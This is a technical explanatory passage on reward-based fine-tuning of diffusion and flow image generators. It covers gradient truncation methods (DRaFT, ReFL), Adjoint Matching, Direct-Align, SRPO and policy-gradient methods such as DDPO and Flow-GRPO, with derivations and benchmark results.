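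Gradients pass back through the reward model, the decoder and the original network, but their weights stay frozen. In a layer with a frozen weight matrix $W_0$, LoRA computes $h = W_0x + BAx$ and trains only $A$ and $B$. If the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $W_0$ has a million entries, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 8 have 16,000 in total. Clark and colleagues ran their small experiments for 2,000 updates of four images each, which took about an hour and a half on four Google TPU chips.

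### Memory and gradient checkpointing

Backpropagating through a layer requires the activations it computed in the forward pass. Ordinary diffusion training runs one denoising step per example, so it stores one step's activations at a time. Full DRaFT differentiates through 50 steps, with two network evaluations in each, and a naive implementation stores all of those activations until the backward pass reaches them. LoRA avoids storing gradients and optimiser statistics for the full weights, but it does little to reduce activation memory because the gradient still has to pass through every frozen layer.

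Gradient checkpointing saves memory by recomputing activations instead of storing them all. During the forward pass, the algorithm stores only the latent that enters each denoising step. Fifty latents contain 819,200 numbers, about as many as the finished picture has colour values. During the backward pass, the algorithm reruns one step from its stored latent to recover the activations, differentiates the step, and discards the activations before moving to the next noisier step. Peak memory is close to that of a single step, but every step runs forwards twice and backwards once.

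Checkpointing makes it feasible to backpropagate through the full sampling chain, but doing so still takes a lot of compute. Backpropagating through only the last step or two can avoid the recomputation and nearly all of the backward pass.

### Where to stop the gradient

A stop-gradient operation passes a value on unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant when differentiating. Clark and colleagues wrote one algorithm that covers several methods, which differ mainly in where they apply this operation.

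DRaFT-K passes the gradient $\lambda$ back through only the last $K$ sampling steps. The sampler still runs from pure noise to a finished picture, which the reward model scores. With $K = 50$, this is full DRaFT.

Xu and colleagues introduced ReFL (reward feedback learning) together with the ImageReward model. During training, ReFL runs the sampler without gradients to a random late step, then predicts the clean image with a single network call, $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \sigma_t\epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$, instead of finishing the sampling. It scores that prediction and backpropagates the reward's gradient through that call alone. Clark and colleagues drew the stopping point from the last 20 of 50 steps, and *ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) gives the last 10 of 40 as typical. If ReFL always stops at the last step, it is the same method as DRaFT-1.

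ReFL stays near the end of sampling because errors in the predicted noise affect $\hat{x}_0$ more at earlier steps. An error $e$ in the predicted noise becomes an error of $(\sigma_t/\alpha_t)\,e$ in $\hat{x}_0$. At $\alpha_t = 0.8$ and $\sigma_t = 0.6$ the error shrinks by a quarter, but at $\alpha_t = 0.1$ it grows about tenfold.

AlignProp (Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) also backpropagates a reward through the denoising steps into LoRA weights, and it randomly chooses how many steps to differentiate. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups AlignProp with DRaFT and ReFL among the methods that in practice train on the late steps.

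DRaFT-LV, for "low variance", computes several gradients from each generated picture. Generating a picture takes 50 steps, and DRaFT-1 computes only one noisy gradient estimate from it. DRaFT-LV adds a little fresh noise to the finished picture, at the level of the last denoising step, has the network remove it, and scores the result. It does this $n$ times and sums the gradients. Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT-LV with $n = 2$ was about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1 and took about 10% more computation.

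### The 2023 test of truncation

Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the HPSv2 reward for 10,000 updates with different values of $K$, then measured the average HPSv2 score on a separate set of prompts. They used the same hyperparameters for ReFL and all the DRaFT variants.

| Training | HPSv2 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2695 | – |
| DRaFT, K = 50 | 0.3033 | 0.0338 |
| DRaFT, K = 30 | 0.3116 | 0.0421 |
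| DRaFT, K = 10 | 0.3431 | 0.0736 |
| DRaFT, K = 5 | 0.3500 | 0.0805 |
| DRaFT, K = 1 | 0.3467 | 0.0772 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 | 0.0732 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 | 0.0841 |

With the same number of updates, the exact gradient achieved about 40% of DRaFT-LV's gain, and each update took far more computation. Using one step instead of five made the results only slightly worse, so the paper recommends a single step as the best use of computation.

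HPSv2 was both the training reward and the test metric, so these numbers measure how fast each method raises its HPSv2 score, not how good the images are. Clark and colleagues also trained on PickScore and tested on HPSv2. In that test, DRaFT-1 scored 0.2875 and DRaFT-LV 0.2870, so DRaFT-LV lost its lead and most of the gain disappeared.

The full chain's poor result has two documented causes. The gradient's norm grew steeply with $K$, and for $K$ above 30 the gradient was nearly perpendicular to the one for $K = 1$.

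The DDIM rule shows where the growth can come from. Differentiating one step gives

$$\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}\,I \;-\; \left(\frac{\alpha_{t-1}\sigma_t}{\alpha_t} - \sigma_{t-1}\right)\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial x_t}$$

The factor $\alpha_{t-1}/\alpha_t$ is above 1 at every step, because the share of image in the latent rises as the noise falls. Over the whole chain these factors multiply to $\alpha_0/\alpha_T$, which is large because $\alpha_T$ is close to zero. Only the network's response can offset them. If the network predicts that all variation along some direction is noise, then $\partial\epsilon_\theta/\partial x_t$ is $1/\sigma_t$ along it, and the whole expression reduces to $\sigma_{t-1}/\sigma_t$, which is below 1. If the network predicts that none of it is noise, the expression stays at $\alpha_{t-1}/\alpha_t$. Guidance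 probably makes matters worse, because it multiplies by 7.5 any difference between the network's responses with and without the prompt, though Clark and colleagues did not test this separately.

The change in direction follows from the growth. Suppose the last step contributes a vector of length 1 to $g$, and the earlier steps together contribute a vector of length 20 at right angles to it. Their sum is 87 degrees from the last step's vector. Clipping the sum to a maximum length $c$ doesn't change its direction, so the last step's contribution is still only about 5% of the update's length. This fits Clark and colleagues' results. Clipping hard, at $c = 0.001$, helped the full chain a great deal but didn't close the gap, while DRaFT-1 trained almost identically with every limit from 0.001 to 1,000.

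The contributions from early steps may still be useful despite the right angle. Changing a picture's layout and sharpening its fur may well require unrelated changes to the weights, and any two unrelated vectors in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But the experiment does show that, with small batches, the full gradient was the worse guide. Lee and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in terms of bias. Full DRaFT is an unbiased estimator, while DRaFT-K uses less memory but is biased, because its reward guidance is exactly zero for every step before the last $K$.

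### What the early steps miss

Suppose a prompt asks for four wolves and the high-noise steps have laid out three. The last step can sharpen the fur but cannot add a fourth wolf. The derivative connecting the layout to the reward runs through earlier steps, which truncation cuts off.

Truncated training also changes the early sampling steps, because every step uses the same weights. Clark and colleagues checked this by switching the LoRA weights on for only part of the sampling run. When they used the pretrained network first and the LoRA weights only for the last $M$ steps, the pictures changed substantially only if $M$ was at least 10 to 20, though training had backpropagated through far fewer steps. The opposite test, with LoRA on at the start and off at the end, showed that the early steps matter too. Truncated training therefore alters the layout without computing how the layout affects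 the reward.

Sorokin and colleagues found that ReFL made their pictures more attractive but also more alike, with similar faces and recurring patches of light. When they used the pretrained model for the first 10 of 40 steps and the ReFL-trained model for the remaining 30, the pictures became noticeably more varied without looking worse. Quality fell when the trained model handled fewer than about 30 steps. Their explanation is that the trained network generates the whole path during training, so the latents that reach the late steps already suit the reward, and the model learns little at those steps.

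ImageReFL avoids using the trained network for the early denoising steps. It adds noise to a real photograph up to an intermediate level, denoises it with the network, and scores the result with the reward. It also keeps the ordinary denoising loss and makes every fourth update a standard ReFL update, because training on the reward alone led to severe overfitting. The resulting model needed only 10 steps at the end of sampling to match or beat ReFL with 30.

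### What has held since 2023

Later work supports a short chain more clearly than a chain of one. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) describes reward-gradient training of a video model with $K$ from 1 to 4. As $K$ increased, the overall score rose from 53.16 to 54.36, 55.05 and 55.38, but the last gain was close to the variation between repeated runs. Five steps also slightly outperformed one in the 2023 table. Peak memory in *Diffusion-DRF* rose from 56 to 75 gigabytes, or about 6 gigabytes for each extra step. At that rate, 40 steps would need around 300 gigabytes.

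How poorly a long chain performs depends more on the set-up. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) trained a flow model on ImageReward and gave every method roughly the same running time. When sampling without added noise, DRaFT with $K = 40$ scored 24.06 on HPSv2, against 24.37 for $K = 1$. The difference was within experimental error, and the $K = 40$ images were considerably more varied. When sampling with noise at every step, $K = 40$ scored only 19.98, against 24.61 for $K = 1$.

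Truncation remains common. *Bird-SR* (2026), on sharpening low-resolution photographs, cites the same problems of memory and instability. For real photographs, it samples from pure noise and trains only the final step. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (October 2026) still presents DRaFT and ReFL, along with adjoint methods, as the ways to pass a reward gradient through the generator.

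### Adjoint Matching

In control theory, the slope $\lambda_t$ is called the adjoint. Adjoint Matching computes an adjoint for every step of the sampler and trains the network at each step separately to match it, instead of using it to differentiate the chain.

The derivation treats sampling as a continuous process. Let $s$ run from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image, the opposite direction to $t$. The latent then follows

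$$dX_s = \big(b(X_s,s) + \sigma(s)\,u(X_s,s)\big)\,ds + \sigma(s)\,dB_s$$

Here $b$ is the movement that the pretrained model prescribes, $dB_s$ is fresh random noise of strength $\sigma(s)$, and the control $u$ is everything that fine-tuning adds. Training looks for the control that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(X_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \|u(X_s,s)\|^2\,ds\right]$$

The integral is another form of the KL penalty and measures how far the trained process departs from the pretrained one, given the same starting noise. Instead of weighting the penalty by $\beta$, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues multiply the reward model's score by a number $\lambda$, so a large $\lambda$ has the same effect as a small $\beta$.

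The adjoint $a(s)$ is the slope of the remaining cost with respect to $X_s$. It starts at the finished image as $a(1) = -\nabla r(X_1)$, with a minus sign because it tracks a cost, and it obeys an equation that the algorithm solves backwards in time:

$$\frac{da}{ds} = -(\nabla b)^\top a \;-\; (\nabla u)^\top\big(\sigma a + u\big)$$

Solving this and integrating over $s$ gives the ordinary pathwise gradient, with all its troubles. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues made two changes.

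The method turns the problem into a regression. The optimal control at any point equals $-\sigma$ times the average adjoint over all the paths that start there, so the algorithm can hold the adjoint fixed and minimise the squared distance $\|u + \sigma a\|^2$ at each step. This change alone brings no benefit, because the gradient of the loss is still the pathwise gradient.

Then they dropped a term. At the optimum $\sigma a + u$ averages zero, so the whole second term of the adjoint equation averages zero as well. Without it, the lean adjoint $\tilde{a}$ follows

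$$\frac{d\tilde a}{ds} = -(\nabla b)^\top \tilde a, \qquad \tilde a(1) = -\nabla r(X_1)$$

The lean adjoint equation still runs through every step, but it now uses only the Jacobian of the frozen pretrained model, so the changes that fine-tuning makes to the network can't feed back into the target and destabilise it. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) points out that the lean adjoint is generally not the true pathwise gradient. It is a surrogate with the same optimum, so the updates point somewhat away from steepest ascent until training reaches that optimum.

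### The noise that makes the penalty work

The penalty compares the trained and pretrained processes from the same starting noise, and this causes a bias that took some time to recognise. The optimal joint distribution of start and finish is

$$p^*(X_0,X_1) = p_{\text{ref}}(X_0,X_1)\,\frac{e^{r(X_1)}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(X_1)} \mid X_0\big]}$$

The denominator normalizes the probabilities separately for each starting point. Suppose a model has two equally likely starting points, one that always leads to a picture with reward 0 and one that always leads to a picture with reward 2. Ideal reweighting would draw the second picture 7.4 times as often as the first. In this formula, each picture's reward term cancels with the denominator for its starting point, so both pictures keep a probability of one half. When no noise is added after the start, every starting point leads to exactly one picture,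 so the optimum is the pretrained model itself.

A penalty applied step by step therefore gives the ideal distribution only if training may also adjust how the starting noise is drawn, which takes a second model, or if the finished picture carries no trace of its starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues chose to erase the trace. For a straight-line flow model, their "memoryless" schedule is

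$$\sigma(s)^2 = \frac{2(1-s)}{s}$$

This is infinite at the start, 2 at the halfway point, and zero at the end. The early noise scrambles the latent enough to make $X_0$ and $X_1$ independent, so the denominator becomes a constant and the bias disappears. For diffusion models, the same rule gives DDPM, an established sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. The schedule is needed only in training, and afterwards the model can sample with any amount of noise, including none.

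One round of training on a flow model then goes as follows. The algorithm samples several complete paths with the memoryless noise, computes $\nabla r$ at each finished picture, solves for $\tilde{a}$ back along each path, and fits the trained velocity $v_\theta$ by minimising

$$\sum_s \left\| \frac{2}{\sigma(s)}\big(v_\theta(X_s,s) - v_{\text{ref}}(X_s,s)\big) + \sigma(s)\,\tilde a_s\right\|^2$$

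Setting one term to zero gives $v_\theta = v_{\text{ref}} - \tfrac{1-s}{s}\,\tilde{a}_s$. Since $-\tilde a_s$ is the reward's gradient passed back to step $s$, the trained model's velocity should be the reference velocity plus a term in the direction of higher reward. This term is largest at the high-noise steps, which receive no reward gradient under truncation.

The table gives results for noise-free sampling. All methods were trained on ImageReward, which is not one of the four measures. ClipScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and diversity is the average visual distance between pictures.

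| Method | ClipScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 28.32 | 18.15 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| ReFL | 30.06 | 19.07 | 23.06 | 32.69 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 19.37 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.07 | 19.45 | 24.06 | 36.53 |
| Full adjoint, λ = 12,500 | 29.49 | 18.98 | 21.34 | 48.41 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.41 | 19.57 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.65 | 19.76 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

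Adjoint Matching's lead over DRaFT-1 on HPSv2 is smaller than the standard error. Its main advantage is that it reaches that score with images that are more varied and match the prompt better. Comparing it with the full adjoint isolates the effect of the dropped term fairly well, because the objective, noise schedule and running time were about the same. HPSv2 was 21.34 with the full adjoint and 24.49 with Adjoint Matching. The full adjoint kept more variety, but it had probably also moved less far from the pretrained model. All of these measures are automatic.

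The 2026 paper on improved techniques extends the matching loss to other noise schedules, including ones that are not memoryless. The loss is easy to write down for any schedule, but if the schedule is not memoryless, the bias from the starting noise is not guaranteed to cancel.

*Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) uses the frozen model in a similar way for one-step generators, which turn noise into a picture in a single pass. The method adds noise to the generator's output and asks how the reward would slope at that noise level. To find out, it starts $K$ short denoising runs from the noisy picture $x_t$ with the frozen reference model, which gives clean pictures $\hat{x}_0^{(k)}$, and averages their reward gradients:

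$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k\,\nabla_{x_t} r\big(\hat x_0^{(k)}\big), \qquad \omega_k = \frac{e^{r(\hat x_0^{(k)})}}{\sum_j e^{r(\hat x_0^{(j)})}}$$

Runs that end in a higher-reward image get more weight, which gives an estimate of the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{r(x_0)} \mid x_t]$. This gradient also determines the optimal control in Adjoint Matching. The short runs are accurate at low noise, where $x_t$ nearly determines the final image. They are less accurate at high noise, but the correction is also less sensitive to any single run there.

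### Direct-Align

Shen and colleagues avoid the chain altogether. Their method, Direct-Align, begins with a finished picture $x_0$, which the model generates without gradients. The algorithm adds noise $\epsilon$ of its own choosing to reach any level it likes, $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t\epsilon$. Since it knows the noise, it could get the picture back exactly by subtraction. That would leave the model nothing to do, so the algorithm removes most of the noise by subtraction and leaves a small amount $\Delta\sigma$ to the network:

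$$\hat x = \frac{x_t - \Delta\sigma\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - (\sigma_t - \Delta\sigma)\,\epsilon}{\alpha_t} = x_0 + \frac{\Delta\sigma}{\alpha_t}\,(\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta)$$

The reward model scores $\hat{x}$, and the gradient passes through one network call. For a latent that is 95% noise ($\alpha_t = 0.05$, $\sigma_t = 0.95$), ReFL's one-step guess would multiply an error in the predicted noise by 19. Shen and colleagues' method would multiply it by 0.5 with $\Delta\sigma = 0.025$, one of the values they illustrate. They report that the picture's coarse structure survives even at this noise level, and that a quarter of the way through sampling the recovered picture is almost indistinguishable from the original.

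Direct-Align introduces a different kind of bias. In real sampling, a change at an early step alters everything after it, and the product of Jacobians describes how. Direct-Align replaces that product with the constant $-\Delta\sigma/\alpha_t$, as if the early step's correction were added directly to the finished image. The reward model receives a sharp image even at high noise, which ReFL cannot provide, but the gradient still doesn't measure whether a different layout would have scored better. Shen and colleagues observe that the method behaves somewhat like supervised fine-tuning on the images it starts from.

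*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning (2025)* also starts from a clean picture with known noise and trains at all noise levels. But in its formula the network predicts all of the noise, as DRaFT-LV does at the last step. The formula therefore keeps the full factor $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$ at high noise, so the claim of reliable reconstruction at every level looks too strong.

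To find which sampling steps cause visual flaws, Shen and colleagues trained three versions of their model with PickScore as the reward: one on the noisiest quarter of the noise levels, one on the cleanest quarter, and one on all of them. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three pictures and marked the worst one if it was too smooth, too saturated or short of detail. The version trained only on the cleanest quarter got the most marks, though the one trained on all levels still got many. Direct-Align therefore gives less weight to the late, low-noise steps. Because annotators only compared the versions with each other, the test doesn't measure how often any of them produces a bad picture.

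### SRPO

Direct-Align changes how the gradient reaches the weights. Semantic Relative Preference Optimization, or SRPO, keeps that and also changes the reward. SRPO scores each picture against two versions of its prompt, one with a desired description such as "Realistic photo" and one with an unwanted description such as "CG Render", and subtracts:

$$r(x) = f(x)^\top (C_1 - C_2)$$

where $f(x)$ is the CLIP vector of the picture and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are those of the two prompts. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 favours reddish pictures. If a red tint adds 0.02 to the score under both prompts, the subtraction removes it. A bias that differs between the two prompts survives.

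They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, a large open flow model, with HPSv2.1 as the reward model, and wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV for comparison. Ten trained annotators and three experts then rated pictures for 500 prompts. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of "excellent" ratings. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether a picture shows the objects, counts, colours and positions specified in its prompt.

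| Model | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Realism | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untrained | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 0.636 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 0.668 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 0.665 | 38.9 | 29.4 |

Direct-Align alone reached the early sampling steps, but human judges still rated it below the model it started from. It beat ReFL only slightly. The large gain appeared when the reward changed, although the ordinary HPSv2.1 score did not rise. On this evidence, better access to the early steps does not make up for a reward that favors the wrong outputs.

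The comparison also favours SRPO because it was trained with a reward for realism, which the judges then rated, while the other methods were trained on the plain score. Shen and colleagues partly addressed this by adding words about realism to 200 photographic prompts for the untrained model, and SRPO still did much better. When they removed the early steps from SRPO's training, realism fell, and oversaturation and other artefacts became more common. In a further run, they replaced the generated starting pictures with real photographs, which improved realism again.

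## Learning from the scores of sampled outputs

Sampled-reward training makes better-scoring pictures more probable, but a picture's probability can be hard to compute. A language model computes a text's probability token by token as it generates the text. In a diffusion model, many chains of latents can end in the same picture, and adding up their probabilities is impractical. Sampled-reward methods for image generators differ mainly in how they get around this problem.

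### Denoising as a series of decisions

Black and colleagues used the probability of each denoising step instead of the probability of the finished image. They describe sampling as a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for reinforcement learning. The state at each step consists of the prompt $c$, the noise level $t$ and the current latent $x_t$, and the action is the next latent, $x_{t-1}$. The policy, which assigns probabilities to actions, is the sampler. The reward is $r(x_0,c)$ at the last step and zero at every other step.

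If the sampler adds fresh Gaussian noise at each step, the probability of an action has a simple formula:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{const}$$

The algorithm stores every latent while it generates the picture, so it can compute this afterwards by running the network again on $x_t$. The difference $x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta$ is the random noise that the sampler added. The update moves the network's prediction in the direction of that noise if the picture scored well, and in the opposite direction if it scored badly. Over many pictures, the network learns to predict the steps that first improved pictures by chance.

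Black and colleagues compared this step-by-step method with reward-weighted regression, which treats generating the whole picture as a single action. Reward-weighted regression gives each generated picture a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, then continues ordinary denoising training on the weighted pictures. Because the denoising loss only approximates a picture's log-probability, the method optimizes the reward only approximately. It did clearly worse than the step-by-step method, even over several rounds.

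### DDPO and DPOK

Black and colleagues call their method denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). Its simplest version applies the score-function gradient directly. That formula averages over samples from the current model, so the algorithm has to generate new pictures after every update. A second version uses each batch for several updates and corrects for the mismatch with importance weights:

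$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\sum_t \rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\; r(x_0,c)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the batch. If the updated model is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take a stored step, that step gets a weight of 1.2. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the steps in the run. DDPO uses only each step's own ratio, which is accurate enough only while the two models are close.

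They don't stay close for long in this sense. If an update shifts the predicted mean by just 1% of $\sigma_t$ in each of a latent's 16,384 numbers, about two thirds of the ratios fall between 0.12 and 1.6, and the rest lie outside that range. DDPO therefore clips the ratios, a technique from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. With $A$ for the advantage, meaning the reward minus a baseline, each step contributes

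$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\kappa,\,1+\kappa)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. Suppose $\kappa = 0.2$ and the picture was good, with $A = 1$. At a ratio of 1.1 the expression still rises with $\rho_t$, so the update makes the step more probable. At a ratio of 1.5 it is stuck at 1.2 and its gradient is zero, so this picture pushes no further. For a bad picture the gradient disappears once the ratio falls below 0.8. But if the ratio for a bad picture has risen to 1.5, the minimum picks the unclipped term, and the update can still undo the mistake.

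Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, arrived at the same decision process independently and added a KL penalty. They considered passing the reward's gradient back through the sampler but rejected it as too memory-hungry and prone to numerical instability. They wanted to penalise the change in the distribution of finished pictures, which has no usable formula, so they used an upper bound, the sum of the changes at each step. For Gaussian steps with the same noise, that change is the squared distance between the two predicted means, divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. Their update follows

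$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\, r(x_0,c)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) \;-\; \beta\sum_t\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}_t\right]$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the reward and the penalty. For efficiency, it leaves out one term of the exact gradient, which describes how a change at early steps alters the latents that later steps receive. Importance weights and clipping are optional extras.

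With ImageReward as the reward, DPOK generally produced pictures that looked better and matched their prompts better than supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of pictures from the pretrained model did. Fan and colleagues explain that the fixed set limits the model to imitating pictures the pretrained model already makes, whereas DPOK's fresh samples let training move beyond them. They mostly trained a separate model for each prompt, while Black and colleagues trained on up to 398 prompts at once.

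### Adding noise to a flow sampler

A deterministic flow sampler has no Gaussian steps to score, so Flow-GRPO replaces it with a noisy one that has the same marginals: over many runs, the latents at each noise level follow the same distribution as before, although the individual paths differ. For a step of size $\Delta$ from noise level $t$ towards the finished picture, Liu and colleagues use

$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - v_\theta\,\Delta - \frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta}{2t}\,\hat{x}_1 + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\,\epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$$

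The first two terms are the ordinary flow step. Since $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ and the velocity is $x_1 - x_0$, the quantity $\hat{x}_1$ is the model's estimate of the noise in the latent. The third term removes a little more of this noise, and the last adds about as much fresh noise.

At $t = 0.5$ with $\sigma_t = 0.7$, for example, an ordinary step of 0.1 lowers the amount of noise from 0.5 to 0.4. The extra removal takes it down to 0.351. The step then adds fresh noise of standard deviation 0.221, and because independent noises add as squares, the total is 0.415, close to the intended 0.4. With steps of 0.025 the total would be 0.4758 instead of 0.475, so the match improves quickly as the steps get smaller. (This assumes that the noise estimate is exact.)

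Liu and colleagues set $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ and found $a = 0.7$ about right. At $a = 0.1$, the images for a prompt varied too little and learning was slow. Far too much noise ruined the images, leaving every reward at zero. The schedule has the same shape as the memoryless noise in Adjoint Matching, with about a quarter of the variance. That isn't enough noise to make the final image independent of the starting noise, so the bias that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues identified in step-by-step KL penalties probably remains.

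Pictures sampled in 40 noisy steps looked the same as those from 40 deterministic steps, but with ten noisy steps, colours drifted and fine detail blurred. Liu and colleagues still trained on the ten-step pictures, which sped up training more than fourfold without lowering the final reward. The ranking among the pictures for a prompt is still informative because they are all made with the same reduced number of steps. Finished models use the 40-step deterministic sampler.

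### Scoring each picture against its group

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation, which researchers first developed for language models. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the expected reward, which serves as the baseline. GRPO replaces that network with the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt. One round of Flow-GRPO goes like this:

1. For each prompt, the model generates a group of 24 pictures with ten noisy steps each, and the algorithm stores every latent.
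2. The reward scores the finished pictures.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. It computes the probability ratio for every stored step, averages the clipped expression over all steps and pictures, subtracts a KL penalty, and updates the LoRA weights.

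The arithmetic is easiest to see with groups of four.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.801, 0.800, 0.800, 0.801 | 0.8005 | 0.0005 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, the update makes the steps that produced the first and last pictures more probable and the steps that produced the other two less probable, with equal weight on each picture. If only one picture passes, it gets a larger weight, which balances the three smaller negative weights on the failures.

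Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the rewards irrelevant. A difference of a thousandth of a point has the same effect as the difference between passing and failing, even if it is only reward model error. The division also gives more influence to prompts that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. In a group of 24 outputs with one pass, the advantages total 1.9 in absolute value before the division, which is 16% of the total for an evenly split group, and the division raises that share to 40%.

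*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that every step in generating a picture gets the same advantage. If an early step laid out four wolves correctly and a late one spoiled the fur, training encourages or discourages both equally. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) calls this credit assignment problem severe because most visual rewards are given only for the finished picture. Averaging over enough pictures shows which steps helped, but it slows learning.

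### When the scores do not differ

If every picture in a group earns the same reward, each one is exactly average and every advantage is zero. The group teaches the model nothing about the reward, whether all the pictures passed or all failed. For a pass-or-fail reward with pass probability $p$, a group of $G$ pictures is wasted with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

In a group of 24 pictures, the chance that all receive the same pass-or-fail reward is practically zero if the pass rate is 50%, 29% if it is 5%, and 79% if it is 1% or 99%. Prompts that the model has mastered therefore also contribute little. Partial credit helps with hard prompts. Under the counting rule of Liu and colleagues, pictures with one, two and three wolves earn different rewards when the prompt asked for four, so the group is useful even though none of them is right. For prompts about colour or position, they gave part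 of the reward for the correct number of objects and the rest for the correct colour or position.

The problem is not limited to small groups. For a single prompt, the exact score-function gradient obeys

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[r]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta\|^2}$$

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, with the mean reward as the baseline. The variance here is that of the reward across the model's own outputs, which has nothing to do with the sampling noise in a gradient estimate. If the outputs all earn nearly the same reward, the objective is nearly flat, and more samples cannot make it steeper.

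Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a stronger result for language models. A small gradient at the start could in principle grow quickly, but they show that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\mathrm{Var}[r]^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is the average over the training prompts at the start of training. Making the variance a thousand times smaller raises this minimum tenfold. The bound applies to any reward one might want to see rise, including the true preference that the reward model imitates.

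A reward model can rank outputs perfectly and still be a poor training signal. For example, a model that gives 0.501 to every good answer and 0.500 to every bad one gets every comparison right, but its rewards hardly vary. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong but gives clearly different rewards to the outputs that matter. They also show that a reward model can suit one language model and not another, because the variance of its rewards depends on which outputs the language model tends to produce.

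These results concern exact gradients, and the comparisons between reward models assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible output. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. Group normalisation has no effect when the variance is zero. It partly helps when the variance is small, because it enlarges small differences, but it enlarges the reward model's errors just as much.

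### Results of Flow-GRPO

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts built from the GenEval templates. The overall GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, with counting rising from 0.50 to 0.95 and the relative position of objects from 0.24 to 0.99. In a separate run, the accuracy of text in the images rose from 0.59 to 0.92. Supervised fine-tuning, reward-weighted regression and DPO all did worse, including versions that regularly collected new images from the model as it improved.

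The training reward used the same kind of object detector as the test, so part of the gain could come from fitting that detector rather than from better images. Tests further from the training data suggest that most of the gain was real. On 20 object classes absent from training, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. After training with two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On another benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, the score for two-dimensional position rose from 0.29 to 0.54 and the score for number of objects from 0.59 to 0.68, while the texture score fell slightly.

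### DanceGRPO

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, combined group-normalised rewards with noisy sampling in the same month as Flow-GRPO. They used the same method for diffusion and flow models, and for images and video. They say that DDPO and DPOK become unstable with more than roughly 100 prompts, although Black and colleagues had used 398. The DanceGRPO runs used more than 10,000. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DanceGRPO raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.239 to 0.365, compared with 0.297 for DDPO.

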